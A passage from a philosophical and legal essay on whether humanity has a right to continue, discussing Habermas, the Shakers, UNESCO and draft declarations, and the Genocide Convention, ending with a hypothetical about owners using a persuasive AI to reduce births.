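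The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected in a reply to Taylor that a state can't preserve a culture the way conservationists preserve a species. Cultures survive when the people who grow up in them find them worth carrying on. A state can make this possible, for example by protecting a minority from discrimination, but it can't guarantee it without taking away people's "freedom to say yes or no" to their heritage. Habermas thought later generations must be able to criticise a tradition, learn from others or leave.

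Although humanity is a species, Habermas's comparison does not seem to support a right of humanity to continue, because human beings, like the members of a culture, can decide whether they want to carry on. Conservationists can breed pandas without the pandas' agreement, but a programme that paired people off and made them reproduce would violate their rights even if it saved the species.

Taylor's argument doesn't support such a programme either. A Quebec school creates French speakers by teaching children who already exist and would otherwise have learned to read and write in another language. Creating new members of humanity requires somebody to bear a child. Control over one's own body is surely a fundamental right by Taylor's standard, so his principle might justify taxes for nurseries, but not compulsory births. From 1988 to 1997 Quebec also paid parents for having children, up to 8,000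 Canadian dollars for a third or later child, but couples remained free not to have them.

The parallel is imperfect because a peaceful extinction leaves no grandchildren, while a community that gives up French still has grandchildren who may be happy in English and can learn French if they like. Extinction is therefore a much greater loss, but that doesn't give Habermas's opponents a better claim against the living. He wanted later generations to be free to accept or reject what they inherit, and people who never exist can't lose that freedom.

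### Were the Shakers wronged?

The Shakers came close to a peaceful extinction on a small scale. Their leader, Ann Lee, brought a small group from England to America in 1774 and taught that celibacy was part of a holy life. Men and women lived in communal villages as brothers and sisters. They took in orphans and other children, who could choose as adults whether to join. Many left, partly because they wanted to marry, and the villages closed one by one as converts became rarer.

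The celibate Shakers do not seem to have wronged anyone by having no children. They had chosen that life, and they let others choose differently. Ann Lee would no doubt have been sorry to see the villages empty, but she would have had little reason to complain, because her followers were obeying her. They do not seem to have wronged the Shaker society itself either, although it was a much better candidate for a corporate right than humanity is. It had leaders, shared values and a written covenant for members to sign. If the authorities had closed the villages by force, however, the Shakers would have had a serious complaint.

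Their later history also shows why it matters who speaks for a group. In the mid-twentieth century, the leaders at Canterbury, New Hampshire, closed the covenant to new members, but the Shakers at Sabbathday Lake in Maine kept admitting them. If the leaders had been able to enforce their decision there, the members in Maine could have objected that others had ended their common life without their agreement. Their complaint would have come from particular living people, like that of a minority whom a government forbids to have children.

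The Shakers' decline was a smaller loss than humanity's end would be, because museums look after Shaker furniture and people still sing the Shaker hymn *Simple Gifts*. Someone who finds the Shakers' decline sad but humanity's end terrible may therefore be judging how much would disappear, which doesn't by itself determine whether the loss violates a right.

### What official texts protect

Several international texts refer to the survival of humankind or of groups within it. Their wording can show what governments and lawyers have been willing to recognise, but not whether humanity has a moral right to continue.

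The 1997 *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations*, adopted by UNESCO's member states, comes closest to a duty to continue the species. Under Article 3, present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with "due respect for the dignity of the human person". They must therefore not undermine "the nature and form of human life". This phrase probably reflects worries about cloning and genetic engineering, since UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome at the same conference.

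Read literally, Article 3 applies to voluntary childlessness, because a generation that freely let humankind end would not have striven to maintain it. But the article places a responsibility on whole generations and doesn't give anyone a right to demand that a particular person have a child. Respect for human dignity would also rule out forced pregnancy. The declaration isn't a treaty and isn't binding, although the United Nations cites its adoption in more recent principles on future generations for the whole UN system.

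The 2015 *Draft Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind* goes further and makes humankind itself a holder of rights. French president François Hollande commissioned it from a group led by Corinne Lepage, a former environment minister. It contains four principles, six rights and six duties, and according to Verfassungsblog's *The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind*, its supporters hoped the UN General Assembly would adopt it in 2016. The Assembly did not adopt it. Le Bris, a member of the drafting group, explains that it was meant as *soft law*, a non-binding text that courts can use to interpret binding ones and that may influence later treaties or custom.

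The drafters define mankind as including past, present and future generations, much like Burke's partnership. Article 3, on the continuity of mankind's existence, "guarantees the preservation and protection of humankind and the Earth" and calls for prudent activities and for measures to prevent serious or irreversible consequences across generations. Extinction is irreversible, but the drafters were mainly concerned with climate change, lost species and damaged land and seas. It would be a stretch to count a couple's decision not to have children among the imprudent activities they had in mind.

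Article 10 even gives some support to the other side. In the English version that Le Bris reproduces, mankind has "the freedom of choice to determine its own fate", provided its choices take the long term into account. Someone could argue that a unanimous decision to die out would exercise this freedom. An opponent could answer that the last generation has no right to choose a fate for all generations. The text doesn't resolve this, because the drafters left states to decide how to implement mankind's rights.

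Article 14 also gives present generations a duty to guide scientific and technical progress towards preserving humans. This duty applies more directly to companies that develop AI than to childless couples. A company that set out to replace people would violate it, even if it planned to let them die of old age. Le Bris notes that this duty has no matching right, so it could apply even if nobody could complain.

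The main practical advantage of rights of mankind is that they might not require an individual victim. In 2005 Inuit petitioners brought a case against the United States over greenhouse gas emissions. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights dismissed it because it could not determine from the petition whether the alleged facts violated any protected right. Le Bris thinks such cases would go differently if people could sue on behalf of mankind without proving that they had been harmed themselves. In principle, people could bring the same kind of suit against a peaceful extinction, which may have no individual victims. But Le Bris denies that mankind is more important than its members and wants courts to weigh mankind's rights against human rights case by case, so a claim that required unwanted pregnancies would probably fail.

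The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* assign rights to future people rather than to humankind as an entity. The Principles aim to clarify what they present as existing obligations under international law. If Feinberg is right, such rights don't include a right to be born.

The 1948 Genocide Convention has by far the most legal force of these texts. It has more than 150 parties, and its prohibition of genocide also binds states that have not joined. Article II(d) covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". To count as genocide, the measures must be intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In the 1998 *Akayesu* case, the international tribunal for Rwanda gave forced sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage as examples. It said the measures can also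 be mental, as when threats or trauma lead people not to have children.

The Convention supports the idea that destroying a group is a distinct wrong, even when it is done by preventing births and nobody dies. But it protects groups from people who want to destroy them, and doesn't entitle a group to have its members reproduce. If all the members of a small nation freely decided to have no children, nobody would have imposed anything on them. Humanity as a whole isn't a protected group, though a plot to sterilise everyone would affect all the groups that are protected.

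The word "imposing" might be harder to apply to a persuasive AI. If its owners wanted to wipe out an ethnic group and used the AI to frighten its members out of having children, the tribunal's remarks about threats and trauma would support a charge of genocide. If the owners instead used flattery and selective evidence, a court would have to decide whether they had imposed anything. A company that caused the same fall in births merely by making its companion app too attractive would lack the intent that genocide requires.
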